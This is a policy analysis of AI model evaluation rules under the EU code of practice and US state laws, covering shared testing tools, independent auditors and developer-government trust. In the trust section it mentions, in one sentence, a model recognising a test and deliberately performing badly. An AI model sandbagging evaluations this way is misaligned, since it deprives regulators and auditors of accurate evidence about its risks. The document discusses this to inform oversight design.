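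The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 offers one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't listed.

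The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets standards for a good evaluation without naming any software. Under these standards, an evaluation should be accurate and reproducible, and should give a fair idea of how the model behaves outside the test. One way to show reproducibility is to use publicly available tools. Using Inspect might therefore help a little, but so would a public tool from a university or a company.

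Other developers' choices also matter under the chapter, because it defines "best practice" partly by what developers accept. It often expects signatories to at least match the "state of the art", which is a higher standard. If most developers adopted a good government tool, a company that used something weaker might have trouble defending its choice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. They must also publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they take account of national and international standards and use outside assessors. A NIST guideline could therefore influence a developer's framework, but nobody has to run a NIST test.

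SB 53 also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A good result on a respected government test might help a company show that its statement was reasonable. But the law doesn't guarantee this, so a company's lawyers would probably not give it much weight.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report critical incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue. The fine alone is unlikely to change which tests a company runs, though bad publicity might.

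The Illinois law could do more to increase the use of government tools. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. If auditors test the models themselves, they will need software, and a firm with several clients would save work by using the same software for all of them. Several independent evaluators already use Inspect, so auditors might well choose it too. If auditors only check whether a company followed its own framework, the law will create much less demand for testing tools.

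Federal agencies could create demand for certain tests by buying only from developers that use them. In its April 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a benefit, before using it. The agencies are responsible for the testing, so two of them could test the same model in different ways. AI seems to have no equivalent of the certificate that companies need to sell encryption to the government.

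### Whether to require a particular tool

The best argument for requiring every developer to use the same tool is that their results would be comparable. Developers would also stop waiting for each other to adopt it first, and none would lose customers by being the only one to publish a bad score.

A requirement could also get companies to pay for upkeep. The European safety chapter was written on the assumption that it would cover 5 to 15 companies. AISI paid about £212,000 a year for Inspect Evals. At that rate, ten companies could maintain a shared library for about £21,200 each a year. A leading developer could easily afford that, and the library would no longer depend on one agency's budget.

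The main argument against requiring a tool is that AI changes too quickly. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the lead drafters recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, such as every two years. A developer that releases a main model every four months would release six in two years. If the law required a test that the first of these models passed easily, the developer would still have to run it on the other five and would learn almost nothing.

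Companies would also focus on passing the required test, as they did when they wrote design documents to satisfy the Orange Book evaluators, and might neglect dangers it didn't cover. If the test proved faulty, they couldn't switch to a better one until the rules changed.

Regulators could offer legal protection to developers that use an approved tool, rather than requiring its use. A developer that ran the tool properly and fixed the problems it found might face lower penalties if something still went wrong. This would reduce developers' fear that test results will end up as evidence in court. But companies might do only what earned the protection. A sensible rule would protect developers only against penalties for risks that the tool measures, and would expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it.

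For now, the case for leaving the choice of test open seems stronger. But regulators could standardise the parts that change slowly. They could require every developer to publish the number of questions and attempts, the version of the test and how it calculated the score. They could also ask all developers to run one small common test, replaced every year, alongside their own. This would allow some comparison without making one tool the sole basis for judging whether a model is safe.

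### Who chooses and pays independent evaluators

A shared tool doesn't help much if the company using it can hide a bad result or run the test carelessly. The European code of practice therefore requires developers to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable effort. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that evaluators should also get adequate access, for example to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

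The second exception could become important if there aren't enough evaluators. If a government trained more of them or gave them free tools, developers would find it harder to rely on this exception. Government institutes could also do some of the evaluations themselves. AISI, for example, seems to meet the code's definition of independence, since it doesn't depend on any developer for money and reaches its own conclusions.

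Private evaluators are in a more difficult position. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year from testing one developer's models. If it delivers a harsh report, the developer can hire somebody else next year. Even if the evaluator is honest, the developer can choose the firm it expects to be most lenient.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes taking that choice away from the developer. A new federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, and companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. The system is partly modeled on financial auditing, where an independent board with government oversight accredits the firms that check public companies' accounts. The paper favors private auditors under federal oversight on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies less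 independent.

The proposal goes too far in saying that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that companies select. CAISI and AISI also test leading models, although developers usually decide whether to give them early access. But assigning auditors is a good idea, because an auditor wouldn't have to please a developer to get its next job. The clearinghouse could also set minimum standards for tests, which might give government tools a steady group of expert users.

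Developers with good safety records would have the most to gain from an audit, and because joining would be voluntary, those with the worst records could stay out. A law like the one in Illinois could solve this problem by making audits compulsory, and a clearinghouse could then supply the auditors.

Someone would also have to check the auditors. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, but that lawmakers are still learning about auditing and its pitfalls. One of those pitfalls appeared under the Orange Book, whose evaluators were independent of the companies but often couldn't agree with them about what the rules meant. Before audits become compulsory, it would help to have several auditors test the same model separately and compare their results.

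### Trust between developers and the government

A developer that works with an agency on testing has to trust it with unreleased models and evidence of their weaknesses. Officials have to trust that they are testing the same model customers will get, and that the company hasn't withheld anything important. The European code of practice even lists the possibility that a model will recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

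The most serious breakdown of trust so far has been between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and the next month Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

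The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled on a parallel designation under another law and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

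The government's argument has some force, because a military customer would be foolish to depend on a system that the supplier could change or switch off in an emergency. But developers also need some control over their models to fix security flaws and block dangerous uses, for example with the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA. If one agency encourages a company to add safeguards and another treats the company's control over its model as a threat, the company will find it hard to know what the government wants.

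The dispute didn't end all cooperation. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was one of the companies that commented on the White House's framework for early access to models. But a company in that position may have felt it had to take part, so its participation is weak evidence of trust. Other developers could also conclude that it is risky to disagree with an agency that is both a customer and a regulator.

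Agencies could lower that risk by keeping testing separate from purchasing. An agreement with CAISI could specify who will see the results and how long the government will keep them, and bar the Pentagon from using them in a contract dispute. It should still let officials warn other agencies about an urgent danger. NIST could also apply the lesson of Dual_EC_DRBG by naming every agency that contributed to a test, so that a developer knows who worked on the test before running it on unreleased models.
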